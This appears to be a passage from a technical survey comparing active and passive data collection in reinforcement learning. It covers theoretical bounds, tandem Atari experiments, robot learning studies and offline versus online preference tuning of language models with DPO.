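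The learner computes two sets of plausible weights, one from the new data alone and the other from all the data. It widens the second set to allow for a shift of size Δ. From the weights that belong to both sets, it picks the most favourable and acts as if they were true. When the shift may be large, the second set is so wide that it excludes almost nothing, and the learner in effect ignores the old data. Its regret is guaranteed to be at most the smaller of two bounds, one of which is the usual bound for learning from new data alone, proportional to √K for K new episodes.

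When the old data cover all directions well, they make regret grow more slowly than √K if there are substantially more than K old episodes and the shift Δ is substantially below 1/√K. For 1,000 new patients, a million old ones and a Δ of 0.001 would reduce the growth of regret from √K to log K, ignoring factors that depend on H and d. A Δ of 0.03 would be too large to improve the rate. The tolerable shift shrinks in proportion to the coverage. Zhang and Sinclair also proved a nearly matching lower bound for well-covered data.

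Old data that covers only the old environment's best policy isn't enough here, because a different policy may be best in the new environment. The guarantee also requires knowing a valid Δ beforehand, which may be the hardest part in practice. A hospital can measure how its patients differ from another hospital's, but it can't easily measure how differently they would respond to treatments it has rarely tried.

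### A comparison of rates under a Gaussian-process model

Roy, Kushwaha and Dukkipati (2026), in *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that adding about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) active transitions to existing data is enough, compared with 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) transitions for purely passive learning. With γ = 0.99, the difference is a factor of 10,000.

The active and passive rates rest on different assumptions. The active rate relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar states have similar values and every estimate comes with a measure of uncertainty. Roy and colleagues assume that the optimal values are smooth in this sense and that transition probabilities change gradually between similar states and actions. They take the passive rate from earlier work by Uehara and Sun and don't prove that it holds under these assumptions. Passive learning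 might also need less data if values are this smooth.

The active learner has another advantage, because in each round it queries whichever state has the most uncertain value. This amounts to state-action sampling, which helps even a learner whose queries are fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

The proof of the active rate also has gaps. It requires about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) rounds of up to 1/(1 − γ) transitions each, which gives an exponent of 3 on 1/(1 − γ), but the paper reports 2. More seriously, the proof assumes that each training target is the true value of a state plus independent noise. The algorithm computes its targets by bootstrapping, so an error in its estimate of the next state's value makes the target systematically wrong. This systematic error is the source of the difficulty in Zanette's and Johnson and colleagues' constructions. For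 the experiments' default smoothness model, the bound also fails to shrink with more data once states have five or more dimensions.

The experiments are more informative about adaptation because they include a control that collects new data with random actions. Roy and colleagues removed most of the recorded episodes from standard simulated tasks and then let each learner collect more. In the hardest large maze, uncertainty-guided collection scored 109 and random actions scored 5. On a running task with poor initial data, they scored 39.1 and 38.2, respectively. The algorithm in the experiments started from the task's normal starting states, unlike the one in the theorem. Guided exploration helped most where the reward lies at the end of a long path, as the theory of the lock would predict.

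### The settings compared

The formulas leave out constants and logarithms. Where a source bounds regret, the table gives the number of episodes after which the average loss per episode falls to ε.

| Setting | Rounds or changes of policy | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table, logging policy fixed in advance (Xiao and colleagues) | 1 round | At least A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes |
| Table, any later reward (Jin and colleagues) | Possibly a change after every episode of the search, then none | H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes |
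| Table, low regret, mixtures allowed (Zhang and colleagues) | About H + log₂ log₂ K rounds | SAH³/ε² episodes, if ε is very small |
| Table, low regret, without mixtures (Qiao and colleagues) | About HSA log log T changes | Polynomial |
| Linear rewards and transitions (Huang and colleagues) | About H rounds with mixtures, dH with deterministic policies | Polynomial in each round |
| Linear values, no fixed end, infinitely many actions (Johnson and colleagues) | At least about log log d rounds | More than polynomial if there are fewer rounds |
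| Old data and one designed policy (Zhang and Zanette) | 1 change | H²S²A/ε² new episodes for a locally near-optimal policy |
| Old data and active collection (Li and colleagues) | About H changes | New episodes can be proportional to the uncovered share σ |
| Old data from a shifted environment (Zhang and Sinclair) | Possibly a change after every episode | H⁴d²/ε² new episodes, or fewer if the old data are informative |
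| Smooth values, queries at any state (Roy and colleagues) | A change after every query | Reported as 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) transitions, but the proof has gaps |

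## Experiments in which an active and a passive learner train on the same data

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day when the kittens were placed in pairs on a small carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface and to avoid a steep drop. The kittens in the baskets did not, but they caught up within days once they could move freely in the light.

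Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar experiment with neural networks. They named it tandem learning, after the bicycle, because both learners train on the same data but only one controls how they are collected. The lower bounds of Xiao and colleagues and of Zanette concern how much data any learner would need, whereas the tandem experiment tests whether data that were enough for the learner that collected them are also enough for its passive counterpart.

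### The tandem design

The two networks play Atari video games with Double-DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by bootstrapping. Each network takes the screen as input and estimates the value of every possible action. The active network takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Its transitions go into a *replay memory*, which holds the latest million. Both networks train on the same random batches from this memory, in the same order. The passive network plays only when the experimenters test it, and those games never enter the memory.

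The networks have the same architecture and learning rule, and differ only in their random starting weights. The passive network has more information than the kitten in the basket, because its data include every action the active network took.

Training lasted 200 rounds of a million steps, and both networks were tested after each round. Across 57 games, the passive network usually did far worse than the active one. Halfway through training, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, on average. Not all of these differences matter, since the choice of action often has little effect on the game. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training went on.

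The two networks mostly agreed about the actions that the active network favoured, and agreed less about the others. If a player picks at random from 18 actions 1% of the time, each action it doesn't favour appears in only about one in 1,800 visits to a state, so both networks have to guess the values of such actions. When the active network guesses too high, it takes the action, gets poor results and lowers its estimate. The passive network may overrate a different action, one that the active network rarely takes, and the data then contain little to correct it.

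### Bootstrapping makes the errors worse

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes: bootstrapping, the data, and function approximation. In Double-DQN, the network adjusts its estimate for a recorded action towards the target

$$r + \gamma\,\bar q\Big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} q(s',a')\Big)$$

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, q the network and q̄ a slightly older copy of it. If the passive network overestimates the next state, its target is too high as well. To remove this feedback, Ostrovski and colleagues computed the passive network's targets with the active network's q, its q̄, or both.

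When the passive network took its targets from the active network, so that both trained on the same screens, actions and target values, it still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. Using the active network's target network, q̄, removed almost all of the passive network's overestimation relative to the active network, but raised its score only a little. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

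The two networks can still differ when trained on identical targets, because each target concerns only the action that the active network took. The values of all other actions depend on how each network generalises. When Ostrovski and colleagues instead trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games. It remained in others, possibly because even small errors can lead the passive network into situations that the active network never encountered.

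### More varied data help

If the problem is that some actions are missing from the data, a more random active network should produce better data for the passive one. Ostrovski and colleagues did find that with a higher ε, the passive network came closer to the active network's score, although the active network can play worse when it acts at random more often.

Randomness in the game, by contrast, hardly changed the gap. The test used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the player's choice. This makes the outcomes less predictable but doesn't make the player choose neglected actions more often.

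A larger replay memory for the passive network helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its failure. More training on the same data made the passive network perform worse, so it wasn't simply slow to learn. A better optimisation method, Adam, improved both networks but left the gap between them about as large.

### A good agent can decay on its own data

In the ordinary tandem, the passive network might fail because it starts from different weights. In a single run of a similar experiment, Chen, Shi and colleagues (*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, 2025) found that even slightly different starting weights eventually led to a large difference in performance.

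Ostrovski and colleagues removed this difference with a *forked* version of the experiment. They trained one agent until it played well and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the original's games. At the fork, the two had identical weights, so the data came from the copy's own policy. Even so, the copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. It fell more slowly when the copy trained instead on the last million transitions from before the fork, which came from many slightly different policies.

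Ostrovski and colleagues also used the forked version to test learning without bootstrapping. They trained the copy to predict the total reward that actually followed each recorded action, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its predictions for the recorded actions became accurate, but its play collapsed just as badly. A network with fresh random weights also learned to predict the recorded totals but never played better than chance. The player chooses the action with the highest estimate, so overestimating one rare action can spoil its play while hardly affecting the average prediction error.

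These results also count against the explanation that bootstrapping leaves the network with too few independent features to represent a good policy. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) measured the number of independent features in tandem experiments. The passive network had fewer than the active one, but the difference was too small to explain how badly it played. After a fork, the number stayed level while performance collapsed. With two other learning rules, one of which predicts recorded totals, the number rose while performance fell.

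### Linear and non-linear approximation

The networks in the Atari experiments have five layers. The first four compute features, and the last is a linear formula that uses them. Ostrovski and colleagues had the passive network use some of the active network's layers and train only the rest. It did as well as the active network when it trained only the last layer, and it did worse the more layers it trained. In the forked version, training only the last layer greatly reduced the decay, but training two or more layers was almost as harmful as training all five.

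This result is consistent with the proofs that linear formulas can need exponentially large amounts of data, since those proofs concern the worst case. The features came from a network that had learned them by playing, so an institution that has only old records would need another source of good features.

On small control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the gap between the active and passive learners was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that a wide network has enough capacity to treat rare actions separately from common ones, while deep networks tend towards simpler solutions that may generalise too broadly. They did not test this explanation directly.

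### How much of its own data a learner needs

If the passive network fails because nothing corrects its mistakes, training it partly on its own games should help. Ostrovski and colleagues let both networks play and mixed some of the passive network's games into its training data. The performance gap between the networks shrank substantially when these games made up 10–20% of the data and disappeared when they made up 50%.

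A learner's own games also add variety, which might explain the improvement. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, separated the two effects. One network played 90% of the episodes and the other 10%, but both trained on the same batches from a shared memory, so coverage was the same for both. Across 55 Atari games, the network that played only 10% of the episodes still scored far lower. A 10% share is therefore not always enough, and the value of the data depends both on which actions they contain and on whether they correct the particular learner's errors.

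Lin and colleagues studied teams of ten networks that explore separately and pool their data. Individual members scored below a single network trained alone on the same amount of data, but above the 10% player in the two-network experiment. Lin and colleagues think the wider coverage of the pooled data probably helped the members.

Chen and colleagues found that a small amount of its own experience could be enough for a passive learner using DreamerV3, a newer algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. They gave passive learners the active learner's complete record and let them add their own experience at regular intervals. Adding 10% was generally enough to match the active learner. An adaptive version, which collected data only when the passive learner encountered unfamiliar situations, reached similar scores by adding an average of 5.7% across 31 tasks,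 with a range of 0 to 20%.

The 5.7% excludes the interaction that the adaptive version needs to decide when to collect data. The adaptive version runs four test episodes after every 5,000 steps, or 800 episodes over a million steps. In the tasks that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, each episode lasts 500 steps, so the tests take 400,000 steps, about seven times as many as the learner added to its data. They note that testing less often would reduce this number. In a hospital, running these test episodes would mean treating patients under an unproven policy.

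### What this adds to the proofs

On the combination lock, every method fails because the data lack the decisive outcome. In the tandem experiment, the active network learned to play well from the same batches on which the passive network failed. It could do so because its own errors had shaped those batches. Whenever it overrated an action, it took that action, and the disappointing result entered the memory. Interaction therefore lets a learner reach states that a fixed policy would miss and also collect the observations that correct its current mistakes.

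Checking a learner's extrapolations matters even when the data cover a good policy well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which an online learner can do harm by exploring, while an offline learner can do harm by acting on an extrapolation it had no way to check.

But the passive learner that failed used an ordinary algorithm that treats all its estimates as equally reliable, so the experiment does not show that the data were useless to every passive learner. In the forked version, a learner that merely imitated the frozen agent would probably have kept most of the agent's score. The theory of pessimism also suggests that a cautious learner could do about as well as a policy that the data cover thoroughly.

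The ordinary tandem experiment also does not compare adaptive data collection with a fixed logging policy. Both networks train on adaptively collected data, but the collection adapts to only one of them. The forked version with a frozen player uses a fixed policy, but that policy was chosen for playing well and takes few random actions, so it makes a poor logging policy.

### Success with the complete training record

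Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much better results on 60 Atari games. They saved all of a DQN agent's training experience, and several algorithms that trained only on this data outscored the fully trained agent.

The record contains about 50 million transitions per game (200 million frames, with each action lasting four frames), 50 times as many as the replay memory in the tandem experiment. It also begins with the agent's early, unskilled play, so it shows what happens after many bad actions. Hospital records rarely contain similar data, because hospitals don't let beginners choose treatments at random.

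The choice of algorithm mattered too. Plain DQN mostly fell short of the agent that had produced the data, which is consistent with the tandem results. DQN with the Adam optimiser did better than plain DQN, as did two other methods: QR-DQN, which estimates the whole distribution of future rewards and not just the average, and REM, which trains on random mixtures of several value estimates.

Ostrovski and colleagues tried QR-DQN as the passive learner in four games. It matched the active network in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but in the other two games it was less stable or did even worse than the usual passive network. A better algorithm therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, which they attribute mainly to the size of the record. Agarwal and colleagues' results on smaller samples support this. With a random tenth of the record, QR-DQN and REM did about as well as the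 original agent in most of the games tested, but with 1%, or half a million transitions, they did far worse.

Their main scores are limited as evidence for purely passive learning because they are the best each learner reached at any point in training, and finding that point required testing the learner in the game. The choice of stopping point matters because the forked experiments show that a good policy can decay quickly with further training.

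### Newer algorithms

Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless strong regularisation or other built-in assumptions constrain it. Pessimistic batch methods have such constraints, but Double-DQN does not. The tandem results are therefore little evidence of how well pessimistic methods work, but they help explain why batch learners need them.

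Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a newer algorithm, DreamerV3, when they repeated the tandem experiment on 31 tasks, including simulated robots and simple games. The passive copies generally did worse than the active learners and overestimated how well they would do. In a maze, the states on the active learner's final route had appeared a median of 650 times in its data, compared with 37 times for the states on the passive copy's route. Another passive learner had the complete record from the start, and at one point its model placed the ball near the goal when it was far away. Learners with the complete record often improved faster at first, and some did as well as the active learner, but others became unstable.

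Chen and colleagues also gave the passive copy the active learner's model at every step of training. The gap nearly vanished in one hopping task but stayed large in a four-legged running task, so a more accurate model solved only part of the problem. DreamerV3, like Double-DQN, has no penalty for poorly covered actions, and a version with one might do better.

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, tested an algorithm that has some protection against overestimation because it uses the lower of two value estimates and a network design that discourages runaway values. They trained it to make a simulated dog walk and held back 5% of the transitions for testing. They then reset the simulator to the held-back states and let the current policy choose the action. The value errors were larger for these actions than for the held-back actions in the same states. Overestimation also grew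 when the learner trained more often on each new observation.

Voelcker and colleagues made training more stable by replacing 5% of the recorded transitions in each batch with a learned model's predictions of what the current policy's actions would lead to. This suggests that a model can provide some of the correction that normally comes from interaction. However, their learner was still collecting real data, which also kept improving the model. A batch learner's model would have to predict the results of untried actions from the same incomplete records.

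## Experiments in which the same learner trains on active or passive data

In the tandem experiments, two learners trained on the same data, and only one of them controlled how it was collected. Other researchers have kept the learner the same and changed the data, so that any difference in performance should come from the data. In practice something else often changes too, such as the amount of data or the source of the labels, and this limits what some of these comparisons can show about active collection.

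### Demonstrations from states where a robot is unsure

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. When such a model fails at a task, engineers usually record more demonstrations of the whole task from its normal starting position. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) compares this passive routine with demonstrations that begin where the model becomes uncertain, using ten simulated tasks on which the model had already trained.

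1. They let the model attempt the five tasks it was worst at, while a separate predictor estimated from the model's uncertainty when it needed help.
2. For the active dataset, they reset the simulator to the first such state in each attempt, and an expert demonstrated how to finish the task from there.
3. For the passive dataset, the expert gave the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the normal starting position.
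4. They added each dataset to the original training data, trained one copy of the model on each mixture in the same way, and tested both copies 50 times on each of the ten tasks.

The model succeeded in 59.8% of attempts before the extra training, 60.2% after training with the passive demonstrations, and 72.4% after training with the active ones. On the five tasks with new demonstrations, its success rate rose from 32.0% to 33.2% with the passive data and to 49.2% with the active data. Much of a demonstration from the normal start covers steps the model can already do. A demonstration from an uncertain state shows how to recover from a situation that the model's own behaviour led to. The passive network in the tandem experiments lacked this kind of correction.

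Before training, the software rescales the robot's measurements and movements to a common range, and the size of the advantage depends on which scale it uses. The results above use a scale recomputed from the enlarged dataset. With the original scale, the active data led to 308 successes in 500 attempts and the passive data to 303, a difference that could easily be chance. Karli and Fitzgerald think the original scale keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With a differently trained predictor of uncertainty, the active data was clearly better under the recomputed scale (354 successes against 308) and slightly better under the original one (329 against 311).

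There are two more reasons for caution. Karli and Fitzgerald used the same 500 attempts to choose each model's best point in training and to report its results, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. Also, 21 of the 61 extra successes came from the five tasks that had no new demonstrations, and it isn't clear why recovery data from other tasks would help there.

The active data worked only as a supplement. When the model trained on the recovery demonstrations alone, its success rate fell to 28.4% because it forgot tasks it had been good at. More active data didn't help either. Using demonstrations from every uncertain state, not just the first in each attempt, led to a success rate of 68.4%. Such data would also be harder to collect on a real robot, since nobody can reset the world to an uncertain state and a person would have to step in during the attempt.

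### A planned logging policy on a real robot

A well-planned logging policy can produce very good passive data. In *Learning Where it Matters* (Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm learned to press one LEGO brick onto another. To collect data, the robot replayed a single human demonstration until the bricks were almost in place. It then followed a fixed rule for up to ten seconds, moving randomly 80% of the time and straight towards the goal 20% of the time, within a limit that kept it close to the goal. The rule did not change in response to results, so the data are passive. The robot reset the scene by itself and completed 500 episodes in two and a half hours.

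For comparison, an experienced operator recorded 100 episodes by remote control in the same time. Hausdörfer and colleagues recorded a third dataset, in which the robot always moved straight towards the goal. The table shows how often the trained robot completed the final insertion.

| Data | Offline reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control by an operator | 30% | Not reported |
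| 80% random movements | 94% | 20% (successful episodes only) |
| Always straight towards the goal | 20% | 84% |

The random movements made the data much better for reinforcement learning and much worse for imitation, so the ranking of these datasets depends on which method will use them. The comparison with the operator also reflects differences other than exploration. Each of the operator's episodes includes picking up and carrying the brick, so fewer fit into the time, and Hausdörfer and colleagues removed the failed ones before training.

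Active collection did no better than the planned rule. A learner that gathered its own data reached 92% on the insertion, after a person took over the controls 238 times. In a simulated version, an online learner averaged 95.5% over three training runs, compared with 98.3% for the offline learner, and the online learner's results varied more.

This task meets several of the theoretical conditions under which passive data can be enough. An episode has at most 150 steps, and the robot can usually correct a bad movement with the next one. The designers also knew where the goal was, because they had fixed the objects in place. They still had to choose a suitable amount of randomness. In simulation, the learned policies worked well when about 60–85% of the movements were random, but did poorly when 30% or less were random or when all of them were.

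### Continuing to learn after offline training

*Offline-to-online* methods first train a policy on logged data and then let it collect a limited amount of new experience. Theoretical work on combining logged and new data is mostly about what the new data should contain. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) instead asked which of several policies trained offline should get the new experience. Engineers usually train many candidate policies offline because they can't tell which algorithm and settings will work best.

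One experiment compared five ways of choosing a final policy. For each of 23 datasets from simulated control tasks, the researchers trained 16 policies, using four algorithms with four settings each. They then used a budget of a million new steps in rounds of 5,000, with 4,000 to train a policy and 1,000 to test it. In the table, a score of 0 means acting at random, and 100 means the best policy anyone could have obtained by knowing in advance how each candidate would develop.

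| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks one of the 16 policies at random and trains it no further | 16.3 |
| Best | Picks the policy with the highest estimated value and trains it no further | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one | Picks a policy at random and spends the whole budget on it | 64.3 |
| Fine-tune all | Divides the budget equally among the 16 policies | 63.1 |
| Active | Decides after every round which policy to train next | 82.3 |

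The active method fits a straight line to each policy's last few test scores and extends it to predict a future score, with a margin of error. It then trains the policy whose predicted score needs the smallest multiple of its margin added to beat the best score so far. A policy that is improving quickly, or whose scores are hard to predict, therefore gets more of the budget than one that has levelled off.

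The gain was largest in tasks where a simulated robot walks or runs. With a one-legged hopping robot, the active method scored 87, compared with 53 for fine-tuning one policy and 34 for fine-tuning all policies. These policies need long training before they improve, so an equal share of the budget isn't enough for any of them. The gain was slight where an equal share was enough. The active method and fine-tuning all policies both scored 100 at balancing a double pendulum, and they scored 94.6 and 94.1 at pushing an object. With a budget of 750,000 steps, the active method's average fell to 76.6, and on several datasets it did worse than training one randomly chosen policy. Each result is an average of only four runs, which often differed widely.

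"Active" here refers to the choice of policy. All three fine-tuning methods let policies collect their own experience, so the active method's 18-point lead is evidence about how to divide a budget but little evidence about active versus passive data. The jump from 28.6 to more than 60 is more relevant, but no policy received another million recorded steps as a control. The policies trained offline were also very weak. Even when trained on recordings of an expert hopping robot, the "best" policy scored 0.1, although imitating the expert should do far better. New experience may therefore have helped partly by making up for poor offline training.

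### Benchmarks recorded by noisy versions of good policies

Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments use datasets typical of benchmarks for offline learning. The people who build such datasets train a policy on the task, usually by trial and error in a simulator, and then record what it does. The walking tasks come with datasets from "simple", "medium" and "expert" policies.

Xiao and colleagues object to the use of data from noisy versions of near-optimal policies in such benchmarks. A recording policy like this visits the states the best policy would visit, so the concentrability coefficient C* is small. Its noise adds small departures from good behaviour, which help a learner see what to avoid and what might be slightly better. But somebody had to solve the task actively to create the recording policy, so success on the benchmark is little evidence of what a hospital could learn about a disease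 that nobody yet treats well.

Recording a noisy version of a good policy is sometimes realistic. Hausdörfer and colleagues' robot could do roughly this before any learning because the designers knew where the brick had to go. The criticism that this is unrealistic applies to tasks where nobody has such knowledge.

Newer benchmarks have fixed parts of the problem. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses smaller datasets from more cautious recording policies, because operators of real systems rarely allow much exploration. Offline algorithms often failed to beat the recording policy once its randomness was removed, so some of their earlier success may have come from removing that randomness. The recording policies were still trained for the task. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes data from simulated robots that wander in random directions, and data with only short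 pieces of the routes the learner will need. These datasets avoid near-copies of the best behaviour, although the wandering robots can already walk.

In a simulator, researchers can measure a learned policy's true value, but they also have to choose which policy to record, and they usually know a good deal about the task. Medical datasets such as Frost and Harris's Insulin4RL avoid this problem because clinicians made the decisions. But nobody can go back and try a learned policy on those patients, so its true value remains unknown.

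### Preference tuning on fixed and fresh answers

Language models provide many more comparisons of this kind. The model is the policy, a user's prompt is the starting state, and each word or part of a word that the model writes is an action. In *preference tuning*, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The standard theory, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability

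$$\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The verdict is therefore noisy. If one answer's score is higher by 1, the judge prefers it only 73% of the time.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the language model on these verdicts. For each pair, with a⁺ the preferred answer and a⁻ the rejected one, it reduces the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\gamma \ln\frac{\pi(a^{+})}{\pi_0(a^{+})} - \gamma \ln\frac{\pi(a^{-})}{\pi_0(a^{-})}\right)$$

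where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and γ controls how far it may move away from π₀. (In this formula, γ isn't a discount factor.) The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In the offline version, all the pairs exist before training starts, and other models often wrote the answers. In the online version, the model writes new answers during training. The judge is then usually a *reward model*, a network that has learned to predict people's preferences.

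Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compared offline and online DPO on summarising internet posts. They used the same settings for both, and the two main versions started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same human comparisons that the offline version used. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the human comparisons.

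This is surprising because the online version received no new human judgements. Its reward model was trained only on comparisons the offline version also had. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two versions should end up with the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy.

In the terms used for hospitals, both versions are batch learners, and the fixed set of human comparisons corresponds to the records. Writing more summaries is like running a perfect simulator, because the result of adding a word to a text is already known. The experiment therefore compares two ways of computing a policy from the same passive data.

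Swamy and colleagues suggest that the online version does better because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple standard from limited data, and the online version then only has to consider policies that do well by some simple standard. The offline version has to learn directly how to write summaries. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this prediction in two ways.

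- They asked for summaries of just two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge. Adding online training after offline training now raised the win rate by only about 1 point.
- They scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a summary written by a person. To judge by this standard, a reward model would have to know the person's summary, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Online training now gave no improvement, even though a second pass of offline training still gave a small one.

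They also tested whether fresh answers simply make the optimisation easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the result, which is evidence against this. The two tests support their explanation but do not prove it, because a two-word summary differs from a normal one in many other ways.

### Whose answers the model learns from

Researchers often call answers *on-policy* if the model being trained generated them, and *off-policy* if another model did. On-policy data can still be passive, because a model that generates all its answers before training starts is a logging policy fixed in advance. Two studies compare such data with answers from other models.

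Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, tuned a European language model with 9 billion parameters in seven languages. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. They then repeated the procedure with answers from a different model and concluded that the gains depend on the model's own answers, but the difference was small. When they trained on all languages together, the average gain on their main set of tests was 0.4 points with the model's own answers and 0.2 with the other model's. The other model was also only a third of the size, so its answers may simply have been worse.

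Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model generate fresh answers during training, though only in Danish. The model improved by about 0.6 points when trained on the fixed set of its own answers, but stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score when trained on fresh ones. They suspect that a model that keeps training on a reward model's outputs learns to exploit the reward model's errors. The online version had only 16 answers per prompt, and they call the result suggestive.

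Li and Khashabi (2025, *SIMPLEMIX*) found that the value of training a model on its own answers depended on the task. They used DPO throughout and had the same reward model choose the preferred answers. For one of their two models, training on its own answers led to a higher win rate than training on other models' answers in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but a lower one in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). The overall difference was less than a point.

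With the same total number of pairs, drawing half from each source worked best. The mixture beat the average of the two single sources by about 6 points for one model and 3 for the other. Li and Khashabi suggest that other models' answers add variety, because a model's own answers to a prompt tend to be similar. Hausdörfer and colleagues' logging policy combined good and random movements for a similar reason. But all the data in Li and Khashabi's main comparison existed before training, so their results concern the design of passive data.

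### When the starting model rarely writes good answers

In truly active collection, the latest model generates each round of answers, which then get new verdicts. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, even though they treat each answer as a single decision.

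Suppose the starting model writes a good answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts. An offline learner that gets its answers from the starting model needs a million attempts to see 100 good ones. An online learner first needs enough attempts to detect that the rare answers are better. It can then produce them more often, so later rounds contain many good answers to compare.

Kim and colleagues assume that the log-probability of an answer changes linearly with known features, with unknown weights. The learner must find the weights of a target policy, which lie at most a distance R from those of the starting model. The paper measures coverage by C(r), which compares how much the features vary among the target's answers with how much they vary among the answers of a policy at distance r, in the worst case. If a policy nearly always writes the same kind of answer, its features hardly vary,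 comparisons of its answers provide little information, and C is large. C can grow exponentially with distance.

To find the weights to within ε, an offline learner that samples from the starting model needs at least about

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

comparisons in the worst case. For online DPO, about

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}},\ \ C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

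are enough. (Both formulas leave out constants, and the second also leaves out factors that depend on the features and further logarithms. They assume that the hidden scores stay within a fixed range.)

Both formulas contain 1/ε² because verdicts are noisy. Even when two answers are very useful to compare, the judge may prefer the worse one, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. For the offline learner, the number of comparisons is also multiplied by C(R), since only about one in C(R) is informative. The online learner needs comparisons at the start to make up for poor coverage, and at the end, when its coverage is good, to overcome noise. Kim and colleagues also studied learners that receive the exact difference between two scores, and proved that the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n comparisons instead of 1/√n.

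The proof follows the distance r between the current model and the target. After a round of n comparisons, the new distance is at most about

$$r_{\text{new}} \approx R\,\sqrt{\frac{C(r)}{n}}$$

As the model gets closer, C(r) falls, so the next round of the same size brings it closer still. Kim and colleagues call this *coverage improvement*. Suppose C(r) is e^r and R is 10, so that C(R) is about 22,000. With 2.2 million comparisons per round, the distance falls from 10 to 1, then to 0.011, and then to 0.007. The three rounds use 6.6 million comparisons, while an offline learner would need about 450 million to get as close.

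Active learning still needs about C(R) comparisons in the first round, so neither an active nor a passive learner succeeds if the starting model almost never writes a good answer.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that passive collection loses little in problems with one decision, because there the institution can choose its logging policy, while the offline learner here has to use the starting model's answers. Kim and colleagues also designed a better sampler, which draws half of its answers from a distribution computed before training to make the features vary as usefully as possible. With this sampler, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C(R). Computing the distribution requires working through all the possible answers to every prompt, which isn't feasible for long texts.

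In their experiments, online DPO also did better. On a test of general chat, the starting model had a win rate of 32.0%. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%, and three online rounds raised it to 45.4%. In a summarisation test, the offline learner got worse after its first pass over the data, while the online learner kept improving over five rounds. But the offline learner reused the answers from the first round, so the online learner trained on five times as many different answers. Reward models gave the verdicts in both tests, so the explanation that Swamy and colleagues proposed might also apply here.

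### Learning from records how to experiment

The passive learners described so far had to find a good policy for one problem. A learner could instead learn from records how to experiment, and then experiment once it is allowed to act. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*.

In one study, agents learned purely by imitating recordings of an expert working on many small problems. In each problem, some variables influenced others in an unknown way. The expert first changed variables to see what happened, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. In the test, they could act, and the solutions depended on causal links that had never occurred in the recordings. The agents ran the experiments themselves, discovered these links and used them. They could also learn such strategies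 in a more complex simulated environment if the training data included verbal explanations. A language model trained only to predict text could do something similar after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations.

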